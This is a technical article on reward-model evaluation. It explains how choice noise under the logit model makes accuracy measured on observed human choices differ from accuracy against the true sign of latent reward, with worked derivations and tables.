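# Choice noise in reward-model evaluation: scoring against observed human choices instead of the true sign of latent reward

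## Reward models, noisy choices and two possible targets

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number scoring how good the response is. Developers use these scores to train large language models, filter training data, and pick the best of several candidate answers. Most reward models learn from comparisons in which a person reads two responses to the same prompt and picks one. The reward model learns to give the picked response the higher score. Developers usually test it on comparisons they set aside, counting how often it ranks the two responses as the person did.

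People's choices are partly random, however. The same person may answer differently when asked again, and two people often disagree. A reward model can therefore rank two responses correctly but contradict the recorded choice, or rank them wrongly and match it. The usual test measures only agreement with recorded choices, which is different from agreement with people's underlying preferences.

### How comparisons become a reward model

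The method took its modern form in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), which tested it on games and simulated robots. Contractors watched pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, of a program attempting a task. They marked one clip as better, called the two equally good, or declined to compare them. The researchers then trained a neural network to learn a reward function that would explain the answers.

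Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) applied the idea to text in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*. Their labellers compared pairs of summaries of Reddit posts. The team used these comparisons to train a reward model, a language model with one extra layer that outputs a single number, to predict the log odds that a labeller would judge a given summary the better one. They then used reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward, to train the summarising model to get higher scores. The team released 64,832 comparisons.

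Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes several ways companies now collect such data: paid labellers compare responses in a special interface, chat products show users two answers side by side, and visitors to the public site Arena vote for an answer or declare a tie. Labellers often grade how strongly they prefer a response on a five- or eight-point scale, but developers usually reduce the grade to a binary label, with one response "chosen" and the other "rejected". The "chosen" response is only the one the person thought better, and both may be wrong.

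Some comparisons are easy. In an example from Lambert's *Lecture 2*, the prompt asks for one sentence on why the sky is blue. One response explains Rayleigh scattering, and the other offers something vague about light and the atmosphere "and stuff". Other comparisons are close to a coin toss. *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) reproduces two comparisons from the summary data that many annotators had judged. The annotators split 11 to 11 on one pair and were unanimous on the other. A dataset with one vote per pair would store both in the same form.

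### Why agreement with choices became the standard test

Christiano and colleagues used games and robot simulations with a known reward, so they could check directly whether a program trained on human comparisons did well. They could even replace the human with a simulated labeller that always picked the clip with the higher true reward. Summaries and advice have no such known score, so later researchers mostly have to rely on recorded human choices. Because reward models learn by predicting choices, the natural test is how well they predict unseen ones.

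*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) follows five earlier works in defining accuracy as the share of unseen pairs on which the reward model scores the chosen response above the rejected one, with half a point for ties. *RMGAP* (2026) is a benchmark in which each prompt expresses a preference and the "chosen" response is the one that fits it. It applies pairwise accuracy to 24 model configurations and adds a stricter measure that requires the preferred response to outrank every alternative.

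*DualEval* (2026) compares two reward models on pairs of responses with a clear winner by human vote. The better model agreed with the human choice on 87.5% of 120 mathematics pairs and 73.9% of 195 coding pairs, while the other, a public model, agreed on 70.8% and 57.3%. The better model therefore disagreed with people on about 51 coding pairs. We cannot tell from accuracy alone how many of those disagreements were the model's mistakes and how many were votes that happened to go against the response people would generally favour.

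One way around the difficulty is to use prompts with checkable answers. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) did this in *RewardBench 2* because human preference labels introduce subjectivity. A short program can check, for example, which response follows the instruction "Answer without the letter u". They divide older benchmarks into those that score correctness and those that score agreement with a human or language-model judge. Preference Proxy Evaluations has a part of each kind. But only some tasks have an answer key. Lambert's *Lecture 8* gives the example of deciding which of two poems about a goldfish is better, where the only available reference is people's judgment.

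### The random utility model

We need a model of choice to describe how much a person's choices can differ from their preferences. The standard one is the random utility model, in which each option's utility has a fixed part and a random part, and the person picks the option with the highest total.

Take a labeller who compares responses A and B. The fixed parts are the latent rewards R_A and R_B, which nobody observes. (The reward model's score, written R-hat, is an estimate of R.) On the occasion of the choice a random error ε joins each of them:

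U_A = R_A + ε_A and U_B = R_B + ε_B

The labeller picks A if U_A is larger than U_B, which happens exactly when ε_B − ε_A is smaller than the margin m = R_A − R_B. The true sign of the pair is the sign of m, so latent reward favours A when m is positive. Even then, the labeller picks B if the errors favour B by more than m. This random part of the choice is called choice noise.

The probability of each outcome depends on how the errors are distributed. Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, make the usual assumption that the errors are independent draws from the same Gumbel distribution, a skewed bell curve where the probability of a draw below t is exp(−e^(−t)). Bierlaire, in *Derivation of the logit model*, makes the same assumption for a choice among any number of options.

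With two options the calculation is short. Suppose that ε_A equals t. Then A wins if ε_B falls below t + m, which happens with probability exp(−e^(−(t+m))). To average over all values of t, multiply by the Gumbel density, e^(−t) · exp(−e^(−t)), and integrate. Substituting u = e^(−t) turns the integral into that of exp(−u(1 + e^(−m))) over u from zero to infinity, and the result is

P(A chosen) = 1 / (1 + e^(−m))

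This is the logistic function of the margin. Multiplying top and bottom by e^(R_A) gives e^(R_A) / (e^(R_A) + e^(R_B)), the Bradley–Terry formula. With more than two options, the denominator has one term per option, and the formula becomes the multinomial logit.

The flip probability, f, is the chance that the observed choice contradicts the true sign. Under the logistic formula, f = 1 / (1 + e^|m|), where |m| is the absolute value of the margin. The values below are calculated from this formula, not measured.

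| Size of margin | Probability of choosing the better option | Flip probability f |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 55% | 45% |
| 1 | 73% | 27% |
| 2 | 88% | 12% |

A margin measures the difference in reward relative to the noise, so it has no unit of its own. Adding a constant to both rewards changes nothing, and Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) point out in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* that the utilities can absorb the spread of the errors. If the errors doubled in size while the responses stayed the same, a margin of 2 would behave like a margin of 1, and f would rise from 12% to 27%.

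Most reward models are trained using the same formula. Stiennon and colleagues minimised the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula assigns to the recorded choice, with the reward model's scores in place of the latent rewards. Training therefore treats a label as a random draw that could easily have gone the other way on a close pair, while the accuracy test treats the same kind of label as the right answer.

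These ideas are older than language models. In 1927, the psychologist L. L. Thurstone proposed a version with normally distributed errors, now known as the probit model. *Zeroth-Order Policy Gradient for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback without Reward Inference* (2024) sketches this history. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published their formula for paired comparisons in 1952, and R. Duncan Luce proposed a general choice rule in 1959 that makes an option's probability proportional to its strength. Daniel McFadden developed the approach in economics. In *Probabilistic Choice Models*, Heckman (2023) presents the logit as a consequence of random utility, using a traveller's choice of transport as an example.

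Experiments give good support to the model's general claim that close pairs produce more flips. *Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2018) reviews many experiments in which people picked the brighter or louder of two stimuli and were right more often as the difference grew. The pattern also appears when there is no objective answer, such as when people choose between colours or gambles. These experiments do not single out the logistic curve, which Lambert calls "a useful approximation, not a law of nature".

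Christiano and colleagues modified the plain logistic formula by assuming a 10% chance that a rater answers at random, reasoning that people keep making some errors however obvious the answer is. A random answer is wrong half the time, so under their assumption f never falls below 5%, whereas under the plain formula it shrinks towards zero as the margin grows.

### Where the error might come from

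The formula doesn't specify what ε represents, and researchers have interpreted it in several ways. One interpretation is that people are inconsistent in their own choices. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues cite many experiments in which individuals chose differently when repeatedly given the same options, perhaps because their tastes fluctuate.

Another reading is misperception, in which the labeller wants the right thing but misjudges which option provides it. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, use the example of a robot that must reach a treasure quickly on a grid. A person who shares that goal but wrongly believes that the left edge connects to the right edge will favour a path that leads to a dead end. In text, a labeller might similarly pick a fluent answer without noticing a false date in it.

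The error can also stand for differences between people. Sun and colleagues derive the Bradley–Terry formula from annotators who are each perfectly consistent. Each annotator adds a personal bias to the shared utility of a response, and the only randomness is in which annotator gets the pair. They note that the same formula results if the scores are fixed and the comparison itself is random. One label per pair is therefore not enough to tell whether the randomness comes from the choice of annotator or from the comparison.

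What R means depends on where the noise comes from. If the noise lies within one person, R describes that person's preferences. If it lies between people, R is closer to an average over a population, which is how Rho and Lee interpret it. When some standard assumptions fail, for example because errors are asymmetric or labellers have very different tastes, even the majority choice can disagree with the sign of R.

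### Two targets for the same metrics

The metrics other than accuracy are for yes-or-no classification, and Rho and Lee apply them to whether a response is acceptable, meaning better than the outside option of rejecting every response shown. Here the margin is the response's reward relative to rejection, so a positive R means the response is acceptable, and a positive R-hat means the reward model classifies it as acceptable.

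Accuracy is the share of items on which the verdict matches the label. Recall is the share of acceptable items that the reward model accepts. Precision is the share of accepted items that are acceptable. The false positive rate is the share of unacceptable items that the reward model accepts. AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly drawn acceptable item scores higher than a randomly drawn unacceptable one.

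All five definitions require a list of acceptable items, which can be based on either the true sign of R or the labeller's choices.

| Metric | Scored against the true sign | Scored against the observed choice |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | P(R-hat and R have the same sign) | P(sign of R-hat matches the choice) |
| Recall | P(R-hat > 0, given R > 0) | P(R-hat > 0, given chosen) |
| Precision | P(R > 0, given R-hat > 0) | P(chosen, given R-hat > 0) |
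| False positive rate | P(R-hat > 0, given R < 0) | P(R-hat > 0, given rejected) |
| AUC | P(an item with R > 0 outscores one with R < 0) | P(a chosen item outscores a rejected one) |

Rho and Lee draw this distinction explicitly. They write that the ideal label would be the sign of the true reward, but that their metrics are "conditioned on the observed choice" because the sign is unobservable. A few lines later, however, they describe precision as the share of accepted responses that are "truly acceptable (label 1)", although label 1 means only that a labeller chose the response once.

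Sign accuracy here means the share of items on which the reward model agrees with the true sign, and choice accuracy means the share on which it agrees with the observed choice. In the earlier pair with a margin of 1 in favour of A, 27% of labellers would pick B. Those labellers would mark a reward model wrong for correctly ranking A first and right for ranking B first.

Only choice accuracy can be computed directly from ordinary data. As Sun and colleagues observe, reward-model datasets typically compare each response with another only once, so a flipped label can't be distinguished from a faithful one. Rho and Lee call the observed choice the best available approximation to the target they would prefer. The quality of that approximation depends on f, and therefore on how many test pairs are close.

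## How a human choice is turned into a test label

A comparison between two responses shows which one the labeller preferred, but not whether either was good. The outside option lets the labeller say that neither was. But the labeller makes only one choice about the whole set, so Rho and Lee need a rule for turning that choice into labels for individual responses.

### The outside option and its zero point

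Suppose the labeller sees J responses to a prompt. Rejecting them all is one more option, with its own latent reward and Gumbel error. Since only differences in reward matter, Rho and Lee can set one of the values to zero. They choose rejection, subtracting its value from that of every response. The probability that the labeller picks response i is then

P(i chosen) = e^(R_i) / (1 + S), where S = e^(R_1) + … + e^(R_J)

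The 1 in the denominator is e^0, the term for rejection, so the labeller rejects the whole set with probability 1 / (1 + S). The labeller accepts a single response shown alone with probability e^R / (1 + e^R), which is the logistic function σ(R). A response is acceptable if R is positive, which means the labeller would accept it more than half the time if it were shown alone.

Some labelling projects already let people mark both responses as bad. The annotation guidelines in *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026) include a "Both Fail" label for pairs in which neither response adequately addresses the request, and reserve "Tie" for two responses of similarly high quality. Arena voters could also choose "both are bad". *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) studied 1,260,967 Arena votes cast between May 2023 and August 2024, and 17.1% of them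 were for this option.

Their study also shows that the zero point moves. In votes on pairs of models that had not changed, the "both are bad" share for the same pair rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. In fourteen pairs with many votes in both years, the share rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. The same voters became harsher over time. Yet in 2024, when most of the votes were cast, the stronger model's share of decisive votes showed no trend. Voters had raised their standard for an acceptable answer without changing which model they preferred.

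In the formula above, if every vote that isn't a rejection counts as an acceptance, a rise in rejections from 15.5% to 23.3% is equivalent to R falling by about 0.5 for every response. A response with R = 0.3 in 2023 would have R = −0.2 in 2024, even if its text stayed the same. The true sign that Rho and Lee want to score against therefore depends on who the labellers are and when they are asked.

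A rejection need not mean that the responses are bad, either, because people may put off a decision when the options are hard to choose between. *Decision Conflict, Power Logit, and the Deferral Outside Option* (2020) tests models in which the value of opting out depends on what else is on the menu. The ordinary logit, in which that value is fixed, fitted best on 60 menus and the menu-dependent models on 34, by the Bayesian information criterion, which penalises complicated models. The exceptions are common enough to matter. If labellers opt out of hard choices, they will sometimes reject two good responses. A button marked "both are bad" is less likely to be used this way than one marked "skip".

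Labellers may also differ in what they compare the responses with. Economists often use an outside option to lump together alternatives they can't observe. In an example from *Random Utility with Unobservable Alternatives* (Kono, Saito and Sandroni, 2026), an analyst can estimate bus and train use from company revenues but has to put walking and driving into one category. The paper shows that grouping alternatives this way can hide a clear preference between the remaining options. Similarly, a labeller who rejects a set of responses could have in mind rewriting the prompt, asking another system or doing without an answer. If labellers have different fallbacks in mind, zero is some average of them.

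### From one choice to several labels

When the labeller picks one of J responses, Rho and Lee add it to the test set as one positive item. They drop the other responses, since a response that came second may still be acceptable. When the labeller rejects all J responses, each becomes a negative item. Training doesn't need this conversion, because Rho and Lee fit the reward model directly to the probability of the option the labeller picked.

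Under the logit model, dropping the unchosen responses is the right thing to do. Response i enters the test set if the labeller either picks it, with probability e^(R_i) / (1 + S), or rejects the whole set, with probability 1 / (1 + S). Adding the two gives

P(i enters) = (1 + e^(R_i)) / (1 + S)

Dividing the probability of being picked by this total gives the chance that the label is positive, given that the response entered:

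P(label 1, given i enters) = e^(R_i) / (1 + e^(R_i)) = σ(R_i)

S cancels out, so the response gets a positive label as often as it would if the labeller had seen it alone. If two responses both have R = 1, for example, 73% of their labels are positive under Rho and Lee's rule. Each response is picked only 42% of the time, so marking every unchosen response as negative would make most of their labels negative, even though both are acceptable.

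The cancellation depends on a property of the logit model called independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA). Under IIA, the ratio between the probabilities of two options doesn't change when other options are added or removed. Here the two options are response i and rejection, and the ratio is e^(R_i) in any set. Daniel McFadden used IIA in a 1978 model of where people choose to live. *Consistent estimation in logit models using historical choices as practical consideration set* (2026) recounts that he showed a researcher can estimate a logit model from a small sample of the available homes instead of all of them.

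The other responses to a prompt affect how often a response enters the test set. A response with R = 0.5 enters 88% of the time if the only other response has R = −1, but 49% of the time if the other has R = +1. The test set therefore contains too many responses from sets with low rewards. Suppose every response has R = +1 on half of the prompts and R = −1 on the other half, the hard prompts. With two responses per prompt, the hard prompts supply 58% of the test items. With ten, they supply 69%. A reward model that makes most of its mistakes on hard prompts will score worse on this test than on an even sample of responses.

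The negatives from one rejection are also not independent, because they all record the same decision. In 1,000 sets of ten responses, all with R = −1, the labeller accepts a response in 786 sets on average. This produces 786 wrong positive labels, and the other 214 sets produce about 2,140 correct negative labels. About 27% of the labels are therefore positive, which matches σ(−1). Treating all 2,920 or so labels as independent gives a standard error of 0.8 percentage points for that share, but the correct figure, based on 1,000 decisions, is 1.5.

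The usual remedy is to cluster the standard errors, which means estimating uncertainty from the variation between groups of related observations. *logitr* (2022), which describes a software package for logit models, clusters by choice question, or by respondent when one person answers many questions. Keeping only one negative from each rejected set would also remove the dependence, but it would multiply the odds of a positive label by J. In the example with ten responses at −1, 79% of the labels would then be positive.

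Rho and Lee defend the observed choice as the best available approximation. If the logit model holds, this is reasonable for data with one choice per set, because for every response included, the label is more likely to be right than wrong. The remaining wrong labels still distort accuracy, precision and recall, and a developer who can collect more labels can get a better approximation.

### When responses resemble each other

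Independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) often fails. In an example from *RLHF and IIA* (2023), people are equally likely to prefer "dog" or "cat", so each gets half of the choices. If "feline" becomes a third option, the logit model gives each answer a third, so the share for "dog" falls from a half to a third merely because "cat" has a synonym. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2025) traces an older version of this example, about red and blue buses, to Gérard Debreu in 1960, and cites evidence that many real datasets violate IIA.

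The problem comes from assuming that the errors are independent. Anyone who happens to favour "cat" will also favour "feline", so the errors of those two options are correlated. The same is likely true of responses that one language model writes to one prompt. They often contain the same facts and mistakes, and a labeller who overlooks a mistake in one will probably overlook it in another.

In an extreme case, two responses are so alike that they share a single error, and a labeller who finds them acceptable picks one at random. If both have R = 0, exactly at the threshold, the labeller rejects the pair half the time and picks each response a quarter of the time. Each response therefore enters the test set three quarters of the time, and only a third of its labels are positive, whereas the logit model predicts half.

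In general, J duplicates divide the odds of a positive label by J. For a pair of duplicates, R must exceed log 2 (about 0.69) before most labels are positive. Duplicates with R between 0 and 0.69 are acceptable but usually get the label "unacceptable". Collecting more labels in the same way won't fix this, because the error is systematic.

Developers can't detect this problem from ordinary pairwise comparisons. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues replaced the independent Gumbel errors with normal errors that can be correlated, and proved that choices between pairs never determine the correlations, while choices of the best of three do. For example, if all options have the same average utility, each wins half of its pairwise comparisons whatever the correlations are. Rho and Lee's format offers three options (two responses and an outside option), so its data could in principle reveal the correlations,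 given enough choices among the same options.

### Why Rho and Lee warn against rebalancing

Labellers may reject far more sets than they accept, or far fewer. Machine-learning developers often resample such imbalanced data until the classes are equally common. Rho and Lee advise against this, relying on a result from Manski and Lerman's *The Estimation of Choice Probabilities from Choice Based Samples* (1977).

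Choice-based sampling means selecting cases according to the choices people made. Manski and Lerman give the example of a survey of how people travel to work. Interviewing passengers at the station and drivers at the car park is cheaper than visiting commuters at home, but the mix of passengers and drivers then depends on where the interviewers stood. Ordinary estimation methods assume the researcher sampled people without regard to their choices, so they can give wrong estimates on such data.

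Let Q be an option's share of the original choices and H its share after resampling. A reward model trained on the resampled data learns

R′_i = R_i + log(H_i / Q_i) − log(H_0 / Q_0)

where the subscript 0 stands for rejection. Suppose that labellers reject 60% of the sets and a developer resamples the data to bring rejections down to 50%. The share of each response grows by a factor of 1.25 and the share of rejection shrinks by a factor of 1.2, so the model adds log 1.5, or about 0.41, to every reward. A response with R = −0.3 now has a reward of about 0.11 and passes as acceptable.

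Under Rho and Lee's model, this bias changes only the reward's offset, although they write that it corrupts the "scale and offset". The order of the responses has no meaning, so H_i / Q_i is the same for all of them and every reward shifts by the same constant. The statistics textbook *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) has a matching theorem that sampling by outcome changes the intercept of a yes-or-no logit model but not its slopes. Epidemiologists rely on this in case-control studies, where they recruit sick and healthy people separately.

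Rebalancing therefore preserves the ranking of responses, and a developer who knows H and Q can subtract the constant. The developer can also weight each case to undo the resampling. Hosek (1979), in *An introduction to estimation with choice-based sample data*, explains how such weights restore consistent estimates. There is sometimes good reason to sample by choice, especially when one of the choices is very rare, as *An efficient method of moments estimator for discrete choice models* points out. But the result about the offset holds only for the logistic curve. With other error distributions, such as the normal, rebalancing can distort the slopes too.

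Rho and Lee suggest using the imbalance as a diagnostic rather than correcting it. They take a high rejection rate to mean that the language model needs improvement, and a very low one to mean that the outside option adds little information. The Arena votes are a reason for caution, because the rejection rate there did not track model quality. It rose by half in the fourteen pairs of unchanged models that Chen and colleagues followed. Across the whole site it barely moved, from 19.4% in May 2023 to 20.6% in August 2024, although they estimate that a typical model from the later month would score about 78% against one from the earlier month.

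### The simulated labeller

Rho and Lee tested their method on a simulated labeller, so they knew the true reward. They fine-tuned a 270-million-parameter version of Google's Gemma language model on 10,000 positive film reviews from IMDB. They then gave it the opening words of 12,000 negative reviews and had it write two continuations of each.

A separate sentiment model provided the true reward. It estimated the probability p that a text was positive, which Rho and Lee rescaled to 2(p − 0.5), a value between −1 and 1. To simulate a choice, they added independent Gumbel noise to the two texts' scores and to the zero score for rejection, then recorded the option with the highest total. They trained the reward model on 10,000 of these choices and held out 2,000.

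The noise is large compared with the scores. The following figures come from the multinomial logit formula with standard Gumbel noise.

| Responses shown | Chance that the labeller accepts one |
|---|---|
| One at +1 | 73% |
| One at −1 | 27% |
| Two at −1 | 42% |
| Ten at −1 | 79% |

A response at −1 has the lowest possible score, so every acceptance in the last three rows produces a wrong label. Each of the ten bad responses gets its own draw of noise, and one draw is usually large enough for that response to be chosen over rejection. The simulated labeller accepts something from ten of the worst possible responses more often than it accepts a single response with the best possible score. This depends on the errors being independent. If the ten responses shared one error, the acceptance rate would be 27%, the same as for a single response at −1.

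Even the clearest items in this simulation, those at either end of the scale, get the wrong label 27% of the time. The noise level is a setting of the simulation, not an estimate of how people behave. If Rho and Lee had multiplied the scores by five before adding the noise, these items would have gotten the wrong label less than 1% of the time.

Rho and Lee used the reward model for best-of-N sampling, in which a language model writes N responses and the one with the highest score is returned. A false positive here is a returned response that the reward model accepts, by scoring it above zero, although its true reward is negative. The number of false positives rose from 104 with one candidate to 210 with 32, even though the average true reward also rose. They explain that each additional bad candidate is another chance for the reward model to overrate one. Part of the increase must also come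 from accepting more responses overall, since the highest of 32 scores is more likely to be above zero than a single score.

Rho and Lee's proposed guardrail generates the 32 candidates in two batches of 16. After each batch, the best score so far must pass a threshold, and if it fails both times, the system can decline to answer. The threshold rises with the number of candidates. They set it using prompts on which the reward model accepts very few responses, so that the best of N candidates is as likely to fail the threshold as a single candidate is to score below zero.

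The guardrail reduced false positives from 210 to 63 and raised precision from 88.0% to 94.3%. But recall fell from 95.4% to 65.7%, because the guardrail rejected 548 acceptable responses, compared with 74 under standard sampling. It lost about three correct acceptances for each wrong one it avoided (486 versus 147). Another version, designed for speed, kept the threshold at zero. It cut average running time by more than 22% but had 225 false positives.

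The paper's text describes a test on 1,000 prompts, while the counts for each method add up to 2,000. This mismatch doesn't affect the percentages for precision and recall, but 210 false positives would be 21% of 1,000 cases and 10.5% of 2,000.

Rho and Lee appear to have scored these results against the true sign of the sentiment score, not against simulated choices. They define a false positive as an unacceptable response that the model rates as good, and they count a response as unacceptable when its sentiment score is negative. The reported precision figures of 88.0% and 94.3% support this reading. Even a response with a perfect score of +1 would beat rejection in only 73% of noisy choices, so precision measured on such choices could not be expected to exceed 73%. The experiment therefore uses the ideal label that Rho and Lee say is unavailable for human data. Rescoring the same responses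 on simulated choices would show how much each metric differs between the two labels.

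## What accuracy on observed choices measures

We can calculate the gap in accuracy between the two targets from the choice model alone, without running a simulation. The simplest case is a test on pairs of responses.

### A ceiling and a cost for each error

Take a pair with margin m. The labeller picks the better response, meaning the one with the higher latent reward, with probability σ(|m|), and the worse one with probability f = 1 − σ(|m|). A reward model that ranks the pair correctly therefore agrees with the labeller with probability σ(|m|), and one that ranks it wrongly agrees with probability 1 − σ(|m|). The mistake lowers the chance of agreement by

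2σ(|m|) − 1 = tanh(|m|/2)

The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, is 0 when the margin is zero and approaches 1 as the margin grows. Here it equals 1 − 2f, which is the share of labellers who would pick the better response minus the share who would pick the worse one. Averaging over all the test pairs gives

choice accuracy = E[σ(|m|)] − E[tanh(|m|/2) × wrong]

where E stands for the average over pairs, and "wrong" is 1 for a pair that the reward model ranks wrongly and 0 otherwise.

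The first term is the ceiling, the score of a model that gets every true sign right. It depends only on the pairs and the labellers, and it is below 100% whenever labellers sometimes pick the worse response. The second term is the accuracy the reward model loses through its own mistakes. Sign accuracy counts all mistakes equally, but choice accuracy weights each one by how strongly people prefer the better response. A mistake lowers the expected number of correctly predicted choices by 0.76 at a margin of 2 and by only 0.10 at a margin of 0.2, so one mistake at the larger margin lowers choice accuracy as much as seven or eight at the smaller one.

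The derivation doesn't need the logistic curve. With any other error distribution, 1 − f replaces σ(|m|) and 1 − 2f replaces tanh(|m|/2).

The closer the two responses are in reward, the lower the ceiling. Sun and colleagues calculate average labeller accuracy when one language model writes both responses and the rewards follow a bell curve. On the scale where the logistic formula holds, labellers pick the better response 67.5% of the time if the rewards have a variance of 1, and 84.3% of the time if the variance is 10. The same reward model, tested with the same labellers, will therefore score lower on pairs of similar responses than on pairs of very different ones.

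The identity requires that the reward model's ranking be unrelated to which test labels flipped. That is true of pairs held out from training but not of the training pairs, because a model can memorise their labels. *Robustness of Accuracy Metric and its Inspirations in Learning with Noisy Labels* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with eight points and labels that are wrong a quarter of the time. A classifier trained on eight labels matches all of them, including the wrong ones, and classifies only 75% of the points correctly. With 32 labels, no classifier matches more than 75% of them, and the one that matches 75% classifies every point correctly.

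A held-out score can also exceed the ceiling by luck if the test set is small. Chen, Ye and colleagues derive a bound showing that accuracy measured on 1,000 labels has at most a 1% chance of being more than 4.8 percentage points too high.

### When choice accuracy puts the worse model first

Another form of the identity relates choice accuracy directly to sign accuracy. On a single pair, the chance of agreement is f + (1 − 2f)c, where c is 1 if the reward model is correct and 0 if it is wrong. Write s for sign accuracy and f̄ for the average flip probability. Averaging over pairs then gives

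choice accuracy = f̄ + (1 − 2f̄)s − 2 Cov(f, c)

The covariance, Cov(f, c), is positive if the reward model is correct more often on noisier pairs and negative if it is correct more often on clearer ones. In *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels*, Toner and Storkey (2024) prove the corresponding formula for error rates with any number of classes.

If f is the same on every pair, the covariance is zero and choice accuracy is a linear function of sign accuracy. For example, if every pair has a margin of 1, f is 27%, and reward models with sign accuracies of 80% and 90% have choice accuracies of 63.9% and 68.5%. The gap shrinks by more than half, but the better model still scores higher. Toner and Storkey observed this linear relationship when they trained a classifier on images of handwritten digits after changing 36% of the labels to random wrong values. They measured accuracy on noisy and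 clean labels after each pass through the data, and the results fell almost exactly on the predicted line.

They also prove that no other kind of noise guarantees the right order for every set of models and every dataset. Under the logistic formula, f depends on the margin, so the guarantee fails. In one example of how badly it can fail, half of the test pairs are wide, with a margin of 2, and half are close, with a margin of 0.2.

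| Reward model | Wide pairs correct | Close pairs correct | Sign accuracy | Choice accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | 100% | 100% | 71.5% |
| A | 100% | 50% | 75% | 69.0% |
| B | 80% | 90% | 85% | 63.4% |
| C | 100% | 0% | 50% | 66.5% |

Model A misranks a quarter of all pairs, but these are all close pairs, so they lower its accuracy on observed choices by only 2.5 points. Model B misranks 15% of pairs. The wide pairs it misranks are a tenth of the test set and lower its accuracy by 7.6 points, and the close ones lower it by another 0.5. B gets more true signs right than A but scores 5.6 points lower. Even model C, which misranks every close pair, scores higher than B.

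The covariance term accounts for the reversal. If the same average noise of 28.5% were spread evenly over the pairs, A would score 60.8% and B 65.1%. The covariance term adds 8.3 points to A's score, because A is correct on the clear pairs, and subtracts 1.7 points from B's. Collecting more test pairs would only make the developer more certain of the wrong order.

The example also shows that models with the same score can have very different sign accuracies. Model A scores 69.0% with a sign accuracy of 75%, but a model whose mistakes were all on wide pairs could get the same score with a sign accuracy of 96.7%.

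Such reversals may be less common in practice than the theory allows. Toner and Storkey trained neural networks on noisy image labels and stopped each run when accuracy on a noisy validation set stopped improving. They compared the results with those from a clean validation set, using ten datasets and six training losses. In 93% of the 60 combinations, stopping on the noisy set worked at least as well or the difference was within the variation between runs. They had expected much worse and can't fully explain the result. Noisy validation failed with decision trees. On a dataset with 42% of labels flipped between particular classes, the tree chosen using the noisy set had a clean accuracy 18% below the best available.

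The 93% figure deserves some caution. In one combination, the noisy set led to an average accuracy of 53.9% and the clean set to 75.1%, but the runs varied so much that their ranges overlap. The experiments also compared successive versions of one network, which probably make similar mistakes. The order reverses only if the models make different mistakes, and reward models from different developers may differ more in this way.

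### Is the weighting a defect?

Choice accuracy is useful in its own right because it equals the chance that a user would pick the same response as the reward model, provided the user's choices vary in the same way as the labellers'. When people split 55 to 45 over a pair, picking the less popular response disappoints ten more people in every hundred than picking the more popular one. With a split of 88 to 12, it disappoints 76 more, so by this standard a mistake on the more lopsided pair should count for more.

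*Ranking and empirical minimization of U-statistics* measures a ranking rule by the probability that it puts two random items in the opposite order to their observed labels. This definition scores the rule against the noisy observed order and doesn't assume a hidden true order.

*Preference learning made easy* (Zhang and Ranganath, 2025) contains a formal argument for counting how decisive each preference is. It sets two conditions for evaluating a language model with preference data. For one prompt and two fixed responses, the score must rise with the probability that people prefer the model's response. Over many prompts and responses, the score must weight each case by how often it occurs. Zhang and Ranganath prove that both conditions are met only by a form of win rate, which is how often people prefer the model's response to an alternative. A score based only on true signs would fail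 the first condition, because it would treat a 55% preference and an 88% preference as equal.

However, their conditions allow the penalty for a mistake to be any strictly increasing function of the preference probability, not only tanh. If the penalty were the log odds, it would be proportional to the margin, and a mistake at a margin of 2 would count ten times as much as one at 0.2, instead of 7.6 times as much with tanh.

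Zhang and Ranganath also reject ranking accuracy as developers usually compute it, because the pairs come from a fixed dataset and the language model in use may rarely write anything like them. They cite earlier experiments in which ranking accuracy correlated only weakly with win rate. The interpretation in terms of users' choices therefore holds only if the test pairs resemble the responses the reward model will compare.

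A more serious objection is that accuracy on observed choices ignores why labellers disagree. If two answers recommend different doses of a medicine, only one of which is safe, and few labellers know the right dose, their choices might favour the safe answer by only 55 to 45. Preferring the dangerous answer would then lower a reward model's expected accuracy no more than preferring the less popular of two poems with the same split. The flip probability measures how well labellers can tell two responses apart, which may have little to do with how much the difference matters.

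The weighting is therefore reasonable when the noise reflects differences in taste, since a close split then means either response will suit many people. It is misleading when the noise comes from labellers overlooking something they would care about. The choices alone don't distinguish these cases, so a developer who cares about factual errors needs to test for them separately.

### The perfect model scores highest on both targets

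Scoring against observed choices can change the order of imperfect models, but a model that ranks every pair correctly always comes first. Theorists have tried to extend this guarantee to good but imperfect models. Sun and colleagues prove that a reward model that agrees with nearly all of the labels must also get most of the true signs right. However, their theorem requires a choice accuracy above 85%, and the ceilings in their own worked cases run from 67.5% to 84.3%, so even a perfect model would not qualify. A guarantee for noisy data has to be based on how far a model's accuracy falls below the ceiling rather than below 100%.

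Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016) prove a guarantee of this kind in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*. They study yes-or-no labels whose probability of being flipped varies by item but stays below one half. The logistic formula fits this description when each pair of responses is treated as an item.

The error rate on clean labels is, up to a constant, a reweighted version of the error rate on noisy ones. If the observed choice contradicts the true sign with probability f, a reward model disagrees with the choice with probability f when it ranks the pair correctly and 1 − f when it ranks it wrongly. These probabilities differ by 1 − 2f, so weighting each pair by 1/(1 − 2f) makes the difference 1 on every pair. The expected weighted disagreement with choices then equals the share of wrong signs plus a constant that is the same for every reward model. The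 weight is 1.3 for a margin of 2 and 10 for a margin of 0.2, and it grows without limit as the margin approaches zero. A developer would need to know f for each pair to use these weights.

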